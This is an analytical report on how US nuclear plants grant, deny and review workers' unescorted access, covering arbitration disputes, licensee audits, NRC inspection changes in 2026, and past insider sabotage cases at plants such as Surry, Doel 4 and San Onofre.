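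### Denial, termination and withdrawal

A worker can lose access, or fail to get it, in several ways, with very different consequences:

| Decision | When the company uses it | Effect at other plants |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | The official concludes that an applicant is not trustworthy and reliable | The person cannot enter until a full new vetting is complete |
| Unfavorable termination | Someone with access proves untrustworthy or unfit for duty, or breaks the access or fitness-for-duty policy | Same as a denial |
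| Administrative withdrawal | The company needs to finish a late check or look into a concern | Other plants can see it while it lasts, but not as a denial |
| Favorable termination | The person no longer needs access, usually because the job is over | The person can return after shorter checks |

The rule protects workers from lasting harm when a withdrawal of access results from a late check, or from a company inquiry outside the worker's control. The licensee must tell other licensees about the withdrawal, but may not describe it as a denial, even if another employer asks. If the matter ends in the worker's favor, the licensee must immediately remove any record that could link the worker to the withdrawal. Without these protections, a company's failure to repeat a credit check could look like misconduct by the worker.

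When a co-worker's report raises doubts about someone's reliability, the official may withdraw or terminate that person's access while investigating. Both options protect the plant equally well because they keep the worker out. But termination could damage the worker's career before anyone has established the facts, so withdrawal is better unless the evidence is already strong.

### The shared database and the industry-wide bar

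Licensees exchange these decisions through the Personnel Access Data System (PADS), an industry database. All operating US nuclear plants are committed to following NEI 03-01, partly through the agreement that governs PADS. Under the manual, licensees share information about people who hold access, have been denied it, or have withdrawn their applications or consent, and about workers in follow-up drug testing or treatment.

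The common manual lets a licensee rely on checks that another licensee has completed, provided it makes sure that the other program has kept them up to the required standard. This saves time but can also pass on mistakes. If the first plant accepted a false identity, the second may accept it without checking again.

If a licensee learns something damaging about a worker who also has access at another plant, it must inform that plant's reviewing official the same day. If the usual methods fail, it must pass the information on manually as soon as reasonably possible. The official at the other plant then makes a separate decision.

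A denial, by contrast, applies at every plant. No other plant may let the person into a protected or vital area, even with an escort. The person also may not take any action by electronic means that could harm a plant's safety or security, even under supervision. The bar lasts until the person completes the whole process for new applicants.

A worker who has been denied access cannot enter even with an escort, although an ordinary visitor can. The difference is defensible because a company has found a specific reason to distrust the denied worker, who may also know the plant well enough to do damage that an escort would not recognize in time.

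A bar on access is usually temporary in law, because another licensee can vet the person again and reach its own conclusion, but in practice a plant has little reason to spend time and money vetting someone another plant has rejected. Losing access is "essentially a career-ender", according to a union official quoted in *'Unescorted Access' Changes Threaten to Leave Nuclear Workers at Risk*, from the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which represents many plant employees.

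Few figures on denials are public. The 1,045 people with drug or alcohol violations in 2020 give some idea of the scale, since nearly all of them should have lost access or been denied it, at least for a time. Denials for other reasons, such as a criminal record or a false employment history, would add to that number.

### The worker's right to a review

Under 10 CFR 73.56(l), a licensee must notify anyone whose access it denies or unfavorably terminates, and explain the grounds. If the decision may harm the person's employment, the person can ask for a review. The licensee must then let the person supply further information, and must provide an objective review of the evidence behind the decision and an "impartial and independent internal management review".

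If the worker asks in writing, the licensee must also promptly give the worker or a chosen representative all information about the denial, though it may remove personal information such as the names of sources.

The worker has no access during the review, and the rule sets no deadline for completing it. Suppose the pipefitter asks for the file and realizes that the repair firm's manager confused two employees. The pipefitter sends in the layoff letter, and the reviewer reverses the denial three weeks later. The licensee must correct the shared data, but the shutdown and the job may have ended by then.

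The reviewer works for the same company as the official whose decision is under review. At the Nuclear Management Company, which operated several plants, the senior vice president at each site decided requests for review, according to the company's internal procedure, *Access Authorization Program*. A senior executive has the authority to overrule the security staff, but also has a reason to uphold a denial. An executive who restores access to someone who later causes harm will have to answer for it. Upholding the denial avoids that risk because the worker leaves.

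### Whether arbitrators can overturn a denial

Many union contracts let a worker take a dispute with the company to an arbitrator, a private person whom both sides accept and whose decision binds them. Winning may do little for a dismissed plant worker unless the arbitrator can also restore access. *IBEW Nuclear Plant Workers Win Court Case* (2012), an article in the union's newspaper, *The Electrical Worker*, describes workers who won their cases but could not return because the company still refused them access.

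When the NRC issued the access rule in 1991, it assured unions that it did not intend to displace review procedures in existing contracts. The rule said the review procedure "may be" an internal management review. In 2009, the NRC changed the wording so that the procedure "must provide for" one. The industry then added a sentence to NEI 03-01 asserting that the internal review was final and that no third party could overturn it.

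Exelon, which ran six nuclear plants in Illinois, had revoked the plant access of several members of IBEW Local 15 and fired them. Exelon asked a federal court to declare that the 2009 rule prohibited arbitrators from reviewing such decisions. It won in the trial court but lost on appeal.

Hamilton (2012), in *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers*, wrote the opinion for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The reasoning had four main steps:

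1. The requirement for an internal review sets a minimum. Under the 1991 wording, a company could have given the review to the same person who made the original decision. The new wording stopped that, but it did not prohibit further review by someone else.
2. Exelon relied on another sentence in the rule, "Only a licensee shall grant an individual unescorted access." That sentence comes in a paragraph about dividing work between licensees and their contractors. On Exelon's reading, even a court could not restore access.
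3. Arbitration had been controversial in 1991. If the NRC had meant to abolish it in 2009, someone would have mentioned this during the rulemaking, and nobody did.
4. The industry manual could not settle the question. NRC staff had called the manual an acceptable way to comply, but they had no power to reverse the Commission's policy or to let the industry interpret the rule for them.

The second step is the least certain, and Hamilton conceded that the sentence, taken alone, might support Exelon. The third is the most persuasive, because an agency would normally have to explain why it was taking a long-standing right away from workers.

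Richard Posner (2012), another judge on the court, agreed that the decision was sound but found the result "disturbing". According to Posner, Exelon had dismissed one of the workers for failing a drug and alcohol test and lying about substance abuse, and another for lying about alcohol abuse. He worried that arbitrators tend to compromise because they need both sides to keep hiring them. A typical compromise is to reinstate the worker with a final warning but no back pay. That may be fair in a dispute over lateness, but it makes little sense when the question is whether someone can be trusted inside a nuclear plant.

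Posner's broader complaint was that the government did not review companies' decisions to grant or deny access. He proposed that the NRC or Congress create an administrative review open to both employers and workers. Failing that, the NRC could forbid arbitrators to restore access unless they found the worker right in every respect.

The same court later considered the case of John Hofstra, who worked at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin. Hofstra reported a drunk-driving charge, lost his access, and then lost his job. The company refused to arbitrate, arguing that the dismissal followed from the loss of access. The court still treated the case as a dispute over a dismissal, as the title of BNSK Law Blog's *Revocation of Required Security Clearance Does Not Change Nature of Discharge Dispute* indicates. The access rule requires the kind of report Hofstra made, and workers may be more willing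 to report their own arrests if they can expect a fair hearing afterward.

### The NRC's unfinished rule

NRC staff maintained that the 2012 decision contradicted the agency's regulations, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016) reported. In late 2015, the staff recommended a quick rulemaking to establish that only licensees could make final access decisions. The industry argued that a company answerable for a plant's safety must control who enters it. The IBEW replied that a manager could use this power to dismiss a worker without good cause and keep them out of the industry for life. Thirty senators and 133 members of the House wrote to the NRC's chairman, Stephen Burns, to support the union.

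The commissioners voted 3–1 in June 2016 to begin a rulemaking at the normal pace and told the staff to include a robust appeal process. Burns voted in favor but was not yet convinced that the rule needed changing. Jeff Baran, who voted against, argued that the NRC should not rewrite agreements between companies and unions.

The staff then collected evidence and changed their minds. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access Authorization and Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019), the IBEW supplied data on 371 people who had lost their access and their jobs over 32 years. Only 46 of them went to arbitration, and 14 of those returned to work. None of the 14 had harmed safety or security. Exelon described four cases in which arbitrators had reversed its decisions, and the NRC knew of no safety or security problems from restoring access in those cases either.

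Arbitrators rarely restored access in these cases, and the figures are weak evidence of how risky it was when they did. If each of the 14 workers had a 10% chance of causing a serious problem, there would still have been about a 23% chance that none of them did. The data are also incomplete because they came from local branches of one union.

In one of the Exelon cases, an arbitrator's ruling led the company to delete disqualifying information about a worker from the shared database. The NRC then issued Exelon what it calls a "noncited violation", because NRC rules require licensees to keep such information there. The worker never returned to the plant.

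The staff concluded that reversals by arbitrators posed a potential risk but not a significant one, given the other protections at a plant. They also estimated that a new rule would cost a net $4.5 million. In August 2019, the commissioners voted 3–1 to stop work on the rule.

Morgan Lewis' *NRC Ends Rulemaking on Third-Party Reviews of Access Authorization, Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019) summarizes the commissioners' reasons. Baran repeated that the rules had always allowed arbitration. Kristine Svinicki and David Wright relied on the plants' layers of security but wanted the staff to keep watching the issue. Annie Caputo dissented, objecting to a "muddled status quo" in which obeying an arbitrator might break another NRC rule. The deletion case supports Caputo's point, but the NRC could have kept arbitration and fixed that problem by letting licensees mark a denial as overturned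 while keeping the underlying record.

The NRC's 2026 proposed rule does not change the wording on reviews or on who may grant access, so arbitration remains available where a union contract provides for it, at least in the Seventh Circuit's three states. In 1999, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, Ohio, Michigan and Kentucky, upheld an arbitrator's decision under the 1991 rule. Elsewhere, a company could still try Exelon's argument, but it would have to persuade a court to disagree with the Seventh Circuit.

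### The cost of a wrong denial

The case for fast, industry-wide denials is strong. Without the shared database, a worker removed from one plant for threatening a colleague could apply to another the next week, and a former employer that feared a lawsuit might tell the second plant nothing. Common standards also spare honest workers from repeating the same checks several times a year.

Workers are harmed when an official rejects them by mistake, and the arbitration figures allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. If half of the 14 workers who returned had been wrongly excluded and the other half benefited from a compromise, the company was wrong in about 15% of the arbitrated cases, or 2% of all 371. The 2% could be too low, because some wronged workers may have taken another job instead of challenging the decision.

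Companies have an incentive to avoid some of these mistakes, but it is stronger for workers who are hard to replace. A licensed reactor operator takes a long time to replace, so a plant will probably examine the evidence carefully before ending an operator's access. A temporary laborer is much easier to replace, and a mistaken denial does the company little harm. Temporary workers may also have less recourse, because their union's contract may be with a contractor rather than the licensee. In 1991 the NRC took the position that a worker without a union could still sue, but lawsuits are slow and expensive.

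Since access stays suspended during a review, a more independent review would add risk only if the reviewer wrongly restored access. Posner's proposal for an administrative review therefore seems better than either company control or arbitration. It would cover workers without a union, and the reviewers would not depend on the parties for future work. But it would need NRC staff and money while the agency is under orders to reduce burdens, and the NRC decided in 2019 that the existing appeals were adequate. A cheaper option would be for licensees to let a senior manager from another company hear appeals after their own internal review.

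The 2026 proposal could make old denials harder to challenge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would let licensees discard their records of a denial after three years instead of five, unless legal proceedings were still under way. But the rule sets no separate time limit for data in the shared database, and the rule's default is to keep records until the plant's license ends. A worker who applied again after four years might find that the denial was still in the database but the licensee had discarded the evidence behind it. The commission could prevent this by requiring licensees to keep their records of a denial for as long as other plants can see it.

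## Company audits and government inspection

The reviewing official works for the licensee, so someone else has to check whether the program does what the rule requires. Licensees must audit their own programs, and the NRC sends inspectors to the plants. Auditors and inspectors look at how the program works and don't normally reconsider whether a particular worker should have access.

### How licensees audit themselves

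Under 10 CFR 73.56(n), each licensee must audit its entire access authorization program about every 24 months. It must also consider whether some parts need an audit sooner, for instance because the last audit found problems or key staff have changed.

The audit interval is about 12 months for contractors who work off site or without the licensee's daily supervision. Many licensees hire screening companies to do their background investigations, and nobody at the plant sees that work. Contracts must therefore allow the licensee to audit the contractor at any time, without warning, and to take away copies of documents.

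The auditors must be independent of the people who manage or carry out the program, and at least one must have practical experience of access authorization. They report to senior management, and the licensee must correct the problems they find. The auditors can still be the licensee's own employees. An auditor from another department has no need to defend the reviewing official's work but has the same employer, which wants its shutdowns to start on time.

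Licensees may share audits of a contractor. If eight licensees use the same screening company, one of them can audit it for all eight. The others must check that the audit covered the services they buy, and arrange to audit anything it left out. The contractor then has one audit visit instead of eight similar ones, and the savings could pay for a thorough audit. But if the auditors overlook a problem, all eight licensees miss it.

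The rule requires auditors to focus on effectiveness but does not prescribe a method. If an employee of the screening company has been inventing interviews with applicants' references, an auditor who only checks that every file contains a completed reference form will find nothing wrong. Calling 20 of the references would give the auditor a good chance of discovering the fraud.

### What NRC inspectors check

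Through June 2026, NRC inspectors reviewed each plant's access authorization program every three years. Their instructions, the NRC's *Access Authorization* (2023), listed 20 requirements they had to check and others to cover if practicable, with a target of 30. The NRC expected the work to take 19 to 25 hours.

Most of the 20 requirements concerned procedures and records. Inspectors checked, for example, that the licensee verified applicants' identities, repeated criminal and credit checks on time, and warned other plants about damaging information. Under the guidance, they were also to read a sample of access decisions and look for workers who had kept their access after failing to report an arrest or testing positive for drugs or alcohol.

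Two important checks were not among the 20. Inspectors did not have to read the licensee's own audits or establish whether the plant's training enabled workers to recognize dangerous behavior. They were supposed to cover some of these extra items when they could, but from July 1, 2025, the NRC no longer expected them to go beyond the minimum unless the risk justified it. An inspector could then complete the procedure without opening an audit report. Skipping the audits is a poor way to save effort, because auditors are more likely to be thorough and frank if they know that someone outside the company will read their work.

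The program's general manual, the NRC's *Security Inspection Program for Operating Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2026), notes that inspections cover "only small samples" of what licensees do. Small samples can detect a widespread failure but will usually miss an isolated one. If 10% of a plant's access files contain a serious error, an inspector who reads 20 files at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% do, the chance falls to about 18%.

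Inspectors also do not test whether the vetting would stop a dishonest applicant. The NRC does test plants' armed defenses, using a mock adversary force that tries to reach and "destroy" vital equipment. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, the defenders were ineffective in 2 of the 33 exercises held in 2025, which included some at a fuel facility. The access authorization procedure contains no comparable test, such as sending in an applicant with a false history to see whether the screeners notice.

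The drug testing rules already use a version of this idea by requiring licensees to send laboratories disguised samples with known contents. Licensees could similarly test their screening contractors with invented applicants whose histories contain known lies. Fingerprints and credit files would be hard to fake, but the method could work well for employment and reference checks. It would also provide an estimate of how often screeners miss a lie, which neither audits nor inspections now produce.

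### Grades and penalties

When inspectors find that a licensee has fallen short, the NRC grades the problem by its importance to security:

- **Green:** very low
- **White:** low to moderate
- **Yellow:** substantial
- **Red:** high

After a Green finding, the licensee only has to correct the problem. More serious findings bring extra inspections, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down if its performance is bad enough.

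If a violation was deliberate, caused actual harm or interfered with the NRC's oversight, the agency may assign it a severity level, from IV (the least serious) to I, instead of a color. The NRC can respond to violations with a formal notice or a fine, or it can modify, suspend or revoke the plant's license.

In one access authorization case that became public, Exelon received a noncited violation for deleting database records. A noncited violation records a breach without a formal notice or a fine. This was a mild response to the loss of information that other plants might have relied on, but Exelon had been trying to comply with an arbitrator.

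### The 2025 results

In 2025 the NRC completed 12 inspections of access authorization programs, which produced 2 findings, and 12 inspections of fitness-for-duty programs, which produced 1. The table compares these with some other areas. The usual hours come from an NRC staff paper, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

| Area | Inspections | Findings | Usual hours per inspection |
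|---|---|---|---|
| Access authorization | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Fitness for duty | 12 | 1 | 24 |
| Access control (searches, badges and locks) | 53 | 3 | 28 |
| Security training | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Cybersecurity | 26 | 41 | 70 |

Across all areas, power plants had 61 findings, and the NRC rated 59 of them very low in significance. The other two were violations more serious than severity level IV. The public report does not give their subject or the plants involved.

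The low numbers for access authorization may mean that the programs are good. The NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), which explains the reasons for each kind of inspection, states that licensees have historically run their screening and fitness-for-duty programs effectively. Licensees have also had a long time to learn the rules, most of which date from 2009 or earlier. Regular cybersecurity inspections, by contrast, began only in 2022, and the NRC expects them to produce fewer findings as the plants' programs mature.

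The other possibility is that the inspections are too shallow to find much. A cybersecurity inspection usually takes almost three times as long as an access authorization inspection, and outside specialists help with it. The extra time explains only part of the gap in findings. Assuming inspections took the usual number of hours, cybersecurity inspectors had one finding for every 44 hours of work, compared with one for every 144 hours in access authorization.

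The kind of evidence probably matters too. Inspectors can see that a computer lacks a required protection, but an applicant's file may look in order even if the reviewing official was wrong to trust them. Inspectors are therefore likely to notice a missing credit check and much less likely to notice a bad judgment. The results give some assurance that licensees complete the required steps, but little assurance that the right people get access.

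Security findings at nuclear power plants and fuel facilities fell by 48% from 2024 to 2025, while the number of inspections fell by only 10%, from 180 to 162. The NRC attributes the drop in findings mainly to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, but also to its move toward "more risk-informed, performance-based inspection activities". If inspectors have changed what they look for, the drop is weak evidence that security at these sites has improved.

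Outsiders cannot settle the question because the details are secret. The NRC withdrew its security inspection reports from public view after September 11, 2001. In 2004, according to the NRC, the commissioners told staff to "make no information publicly available" from security assessments. They later let the agency disclose only that an inspection had taken place and whether it had produced findings.

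Secrecy is reasonable because describing a gap in one plant's vetting could help someone exploit it. But the public cannot tell whether the two access authorization findings in 2025 concerned late paperwork or a dangerous person inside a plant. The NRC could reduce this problem by publishing short descriptions, without the plants' names, a year or two after licensees correct the faults.

### The inspector general's 2010 audit

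The NRC's inspector general came to review the agency's own oversight in 2010, after the arrest of Sharif Mobley, the suspected al Qaeda member who had worked at US plants. Senator Charles Schumer and Congressman William Owens had asked for an investigation of how licensees grant access. The auditors interviewed inspectors from all four NRC regions, but only one licensee's program manager and one background screening contractor.

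Two of the audit's three recommendations are redacted in the published version, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General lists all three in full on its website. They concern observer training, the shared database and the terrorist watchlist.

The inspector general recommended that the NRC give the industry guidance on covering behavior associated with "possible terrorist intent" in observer training. Existing courses taught workers to notice signs such as drinking, sleepiness, shaking hands and outbursts of temper. NRC inspectors told the auditors that the essence of the program was to help people recognize substance abuse.

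Mobley's case showed that warning signs can go unreported despite such training. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, a licensee's investigation found that Mobley had said at work, "We are brothers in the union but if a Holy War comes, look out." Someone had also seen unusual websites on his personal computer, including one with a picture of a mushroom cloud. An employee who had known Mobley since 2002 was aware of this, but it came to light only during the investigation after his arrest.

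Investigators also recorded Mobley's belief that Islam is the only true faith. Observers should not report that kind of belief, because many peaceful people think the same of their own religion. The remark about a holy war was different because it could be taken as a threat to co-workers. Better training might have persuaded the colleague to report it, though the colleague may have thought it was a joke or wanted to protect a friend.

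The NRC's guidance did change later. Its 2014 report on best practices discussed signs of terrorism as well as impairment. By 2020, the NRC's *Access Authorization for Decommissioning Nuclear Power Reactors* told inspectors at permanently closed plants to check that training covered unusual interest in security, or in operations outside a person's normal work. The 2023 procedure for operating plants had only a general requirement that observers be able to recognize behavior "adverse to the safe operation and security of the facility". Strangely, the more specific instruction applied to the closed plants, where a saboteur could generally do less damage.

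NRC inspectors had no direct access to PADS, the shared database. They had to request information from the licensee they were inspecting, and one described verifying it by looking over an employee's shoulder. Most of the inspectors the auditors interviewed wanted their own access.

The inspector general recommended that the NRC obtain direct access to the database. Inspectors could then look for odd patterns before a visit, such as a plant that almost never denies anyone access, and would not have to trust the licensee to supply complete data. But under the 2023 inspection procedure, inspectors still only had to confirm that database records were "available for NRC review". This wording suggests, but does not prove, that they still depended on licensees for the data.

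The third recommendation was to formalize the procedures for comparing workers with the government's terrorist watchlist, including how often to do it and how to check that it was done well. The NRC had planned to write guidance for the manager who oversaw access authorization but had not produced a formal version. Informal procedures can work well under a diligent manager, but if a successor skips a comparison, nobody else may realize that one was due.

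Senior NRC managers generally agreed with the audit and had 30 days to tell the inspector general what they would do. The watchlist comparisons continue, but the inspector general's website lists no outcome for any of the recommendations. Members of Congress requested the audit because of a suspected terrorist, so the NRC ought to be able to confirm publicly that it has closed each recommendation, even if it keeps the details secret.

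### The 2026 inspection overhaul

On February 3, 2026, NRC staff proposed replacing most of the security inspection program. The commissioners approved the main changes on April 2, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), and the new program took effect on July 1. It retired eight of the 11 inspection procedures, including those for access authorization and fitness for duty. Two new annual inspections replace the eight:

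- **Security Operations:** Resident inspectors, whom the NRC stations at each plant, watch guards at work and examine security equipment. The NRC's *Security Operations* (2026) budgets 16 to 24 hours a year for this.
- **Security Performance:** Inspectors from the NRC's regional offices choose samples from eight areas, two of which are access authorization and fitness for duty. The staff's plan allowed at least 64 hours a year.

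Government oversight of vetting and drug testing now depends on the annual Security Performance inspection, because the resident inspectors' procedure does not cover them. If an inspector hears that a plant's screening has deteriorated, the next visit is at most about a year away, whereas previously it could have been almost three. But the inspector also has to consider six other areas and may decide that they matter more.

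The changes proposed in the staff paper would cut the minimum yearly inspection time for each plant from about 216 hours to between 149 and 170, a reduction of 21% to 31%. The staff paper gives a larger reduction, 41% to 48%, because it compares the new minimums with the 287 hours previously set for inspections of the usual size. The final totals may differ a little, because the commissioners altered the staff's plan for mock attacks.

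Very little of the saving comes from vetting. The retired inspections of access authorization and fitness for duty usually took an average of 8 hours a year each over the three-year cycle. Together they made up less than 6% of the old total.

The NRC staff argued that the old program concentrated on compliance with separate requirements, and that inspectors should spend more time watching how well licensees perform in the most important areas. Combining visits would also save travel costs and spread the work more evenly. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* defends a broader change, a 38% cut in inspection hours across the agency's whole reactor program. It cites clear evidence that plants have performed better since the program began in 2000, and notes that Congress and the president had both called for changes.

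The argument for observing performance is persuasive for guards, because an inspector can watch them search a truck. It is weaker for vetting, which mostly happens in offices and produces records. An inspector will learn more from reading a reviewing official's past decisions than from watching that official work for an hour.

The staff acknowledged that inspectors might miss more violations in lower-risk areas and that some areas might no longer get regular inspections. They also warned that the NRC could be slower to discover cybersecurity problems, since those inspections would take place every three years instead of every two. Cybersecurity accounted for two-thirds of the findings at power plants in 2025, so it seems an odd area to inspect less often.

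Industry representatives generally supported the consolidation but worried that flexible inspections would be harder to prepare for. That could benefit security, because a licensee that doesn't know which files an inspector will request has to keep all of them in good order.

Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects to the overhaul because the NRC is cutting inspections while it weakens the rules. Critics can also point to the NRC's history with performance indicators, the figures that licensees report every quarter. Two of these used to cover personnel screening and fitness for duty. The NRC dropped both in 2007 because inspectors by then fully covered those areas, but it has now retired the inspections as well. According to the NRC's *Security* (2026), the only security indicator in the new program covers equipment that detects intruders at the edge of the protected area. The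 NRC could restore some of the lost information at little expense by having licensees report how many rechecks they completed late and how many co-workers' reports led to a review of someone's access.

The best-known part of the overhaul is the change to mock attacks. The NRC will continue to run these exercises through 2028, giving licensees a larger part in planning them, and will then observe a single exercise that the licensee runs. It will also stop labeling the results "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), arguing that licensees know their plants better than the NRC does and that both sides learn more when nobody is trying to win.

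That may be true of the lessons from an exercise, but the public also learns from an exercise whether the defenses work. A company that designs its own test has a reason to avoid the scenarios it expects to lose. Congress recognized this danger in 2005, when it required the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. The staff conceded that the change might make oversight seem weaker.

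### Longer gaps between company audits

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed 2026 rule would also make audits less frequent. Licensees would have to audit their whole program every 36 months instead of every 24, and off-site contractors every 24 months instead of every 12. The comment period closed on July 27, 2026.

The change for contractors matters more, because one screening company can serve many plants. A company that vets 3,000 applicants a year might start skipping reference checks at a random point between audits. If auditors always find the problem at the next audit, the company will by then have vetted an average of about 1,500 applicants badly under the present rule, and about 3,000 under the proposed one. Some of them will have moved to other plants, whose licensees may have relied on the same checks.

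The NRC could reasonably allow the longer 36- and 24-month intervals for licensees whose last few audits had found little, and keep the present intervals for everyone else. It could also require inspectors to read the latest audit report during their annual visit, which would take a few hours and help them decide what to inspect next.

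## Insider cases at nuclear plants and what the program can and cannot catch

Inspection results can show that a licensee follows its procedures, but not that the procedures would stop someone who means harm. Known insider cases are more direct evidence. There are few of them, and most of the best-documented ones predate the present US rule or fall outside it:

| Case | Who had access | Relation to the present US rule |
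|---|---|---|
| Surry, Virginia, 1979 | Two employees training as reactor operators | 12 years before the first version |
| Koeberg, South Africa, 1982 | A saboteur working with the African National Congress | Foreign plant, not yet operating |
| Sharif Mobley, 2002–2008 | A laborer at six US plants | Under the 1991 rule and, from 2003, a stricter order |
| San Onofre, California, 2012 | Unknown, possibly an employee | Fully covered |
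| Doel 4, Belgium, 2014 | An unidentified employee or subcontractor | Foreign plant |

### Surry and Koeberg: sabotage for a cause

On May 7, 1979, the company that ran the Surry plant discovered during an inspection that someone had tried to damage new reactor fuel, according to the NRC's *Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979). The FBI investigated, and two company employees surrendered on June 19, the NRC reported that November. They held a press conference to explain that they had wanted to dramatize safety problems at the plant, according to *The Texas Observer* (1981). The NRC investigated their claims and refuted most of them, and both employees went to prison.

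The discovery came about four weeks before the NRC commissioners' June 1979 meeting on federal clearances for plant workers.

Today the two trainees would probably belong to the critical group, so they would have a clinical interview before getting access. But the interviewer would be looking for mental disorder, not a grievance like theirs. Co-workers may well have heard them complain about safety. A licensee can't treat such complaints as a warning sign, though, because it depends on workers to raise safety concerns and the law forbids punishing those who do. A complaint process the trainees trusted might have helped more than any of the checks.

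The most spectacular known case happened three years later at Koeberg, as *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) recounts. Rodney Wilkinson, who was working with the African National Congress in its fight against apartheid, set off explosives at the reactor before the plant had started operating. He does not seem to have intended to spread radioactivity.

Screening might have uncovered a link to the ANC, but many South Africans opposed apartheid without resorting to bombing. Searching everyone at the gate would have been more useful, because it can find explosives without anyone guessing a worker's politics.

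The US program could also miss an attack at that stage, because it doesn't have to be running until just before fuel enters the protected area. The experts whom Branch and Baker consulted for the NRC in 2009 worried about explosives hidden at construction sites, and about damage that would have no effect until the plant was running. Branch and Baker concluded that ordinary construction practice did not protect adequately against these threats. Contractors were unlikely to adopt security measures unless the site's owner demanded them, and owners usually decided what to demand based on cost.

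### Sharif Mobley: a warning that nobody passed on

Mobley was a possible threat, but there is no public evidence that he tried to harm a plant. He carried supplies and did maintenance work, and according to Bunn and Sagan, he could not enter vital areas. He also had no access to computer systems or restricted security information.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that Mobley spent 76 of his 88 weeks of plant work at the neighboring Salem and Hope Creek plants and two to four weeks at each of the others. Supervisors at the other plants had little chance to learn how he normally behaved, but his colleagues at Salem and Hope Creek had about a year and a half. The program depended on those colleagues, because a background check, a psychological test or the watchlist would probably have found little. Yet his remark about a holy war came to light only after his arrest.

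The NRC's *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022), a guide that licensees don't have to follow, now recommends that training cover people who voice views that could threaten a nuclear facility. It also lists unexplained absences from a job and poor explanations for being in the wrong part of the plant. Mobley's remark would fit the first description, though a colleague could still take it for a joke.

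### San Onofre and Doel 4: no culprit found

In late October 2012, staff at San Onofre noticed a fault in a backup generator during routine monitoring, according to Southern California Edison (2012), the plant's main owner. The reactor it served was shut down and held no fuel, so there was no immediate danger. A month later, the company told the NRC that an internal investigation had found evidence of potential tampering. A spokeswoman said the evidence was "not conclusive" (Associated Press, *Possible generator tampering found at nuke plant*, 2012).

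The company ran tests, read station logs, interviewed employees and tightened security, according to HuffPost's *San Onofre Nuclear Plant Investigating Possible Sabotage Of Safety System*. Suspicion fell on a disgruntled employee. Utility Dive described bitter contract negotiations and a steep fall in morale. Two years later, Bunn and Sagan still called the incident "apparent" sabotage.

If an insider did tamper with the generator, that person had presumably passed every check in the 2009 rule. Anger at the company would have been the most likely warning sign, but morale was so low that a large part of the workforce would have shown it. The monitoring did work, finding the fault before anyone needed the generator.

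The damage at Doel 4 was much greater. On August 5, 2014, someone deliberately disabled the plant's main turbine and tried to hide it. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and Belgium's nuclear regulator saw no effect on the safety of workers or the public, according to World Nuclear News' *'Significant damage' to Doel 4 turbine*. But the reactor stayed offline for months. The repairs and lost production cost almost €140 million, according to BRF, a Belgian broadcaster.

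Prosecutors concluded that the culprit must have been an employee or subcontractor of the plant's operator, with access to the technical zone. More than five years after the event, they were still asking the public to identify a man in a composite portrait (Galindo, *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*). Investigators closed the file in 2022 without finding anyone. According to BRF, one reason was that the pool of possible suspects was too large, because the plant had not tailored badge permissions to individual workers and had too few cameras in that part of the site.

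Alex Polfliet, an energy specialist who wrote a book about the case, says there were two attempts to sabotage pumps in the preceding weeks. Polfliet also notes that two employees had left for Syria in 2012 to join the Islamic State, and that after the incident the plant dismissed a number of workers, reportedly about 60, over security concerns. BRF notes that none of this proves who did it. But if the earlier attempts happened, they were a better warning than anything in a worker's character, and the company could have responded to them without knowing whom to suspect.

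The US program would have given only partial protection at Doel, because its strictest entry limits apply to vital areas, and a turbine that matters little to public safety might lie outside them.

### Why organizations miss insiders

Nuclear cases are scarce and companies rarely share them, so Bunn and Sagan also studied failures in intelligence agencies, armies, banks, casinos and other organizations that have reason to fear their own staff. The first problem they discuss is misplaced trust. An organization that sees its employees as a carefully screened elite has good reasons to praise their loyalty, but its managers may end up assuming that insider threats are a problem only at other organizations.

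In 1984, two Sikh bodyguards, one of them a longtime favorite, killed India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi. After a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, her security staff had prepared for an attack from outside the residence. Officials had suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused because it would have looked like religious discrimination. Her objection was reasonable, since nearly all Sikh guards were presumably loyal. A rule that no guard of any background could be alone with her while armed would have avoided both discriminating against Sikhs and trusting every guard completely.

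The killing also shows that guards can be the threat. In one database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts. That supports the NRC's decision to put armed officers in the critical group.

Many insiders turn only after a long time in the job. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from a Russian facility in 1992, had worked there for many years. Others may be coerced into helping without ever turning. In 2004, robbers in Northern Ireland took the families of two bank managers hostage and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. As Bunn and Sagan point out, no background check or monitoring can stop people from protecting their families.

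Organizations also miss obvious warnings. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues for years before killing 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, the Army was short of people with his specialty, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim would look like discrimination. Hasan's evaluations stayed positive, and colleagues knew they would not have to deal with him for much longer. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each believed the other was watching his emails to a suspected terrorist.

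A nuclear plant has some protection against this kind of failure, because one reviewing official receives every report and a worker's bad record is passed on to the next plant. But a supervisor who needs a crew until the end of a refueling shutdown has much the same reason to wait as Hasan's superiors had.

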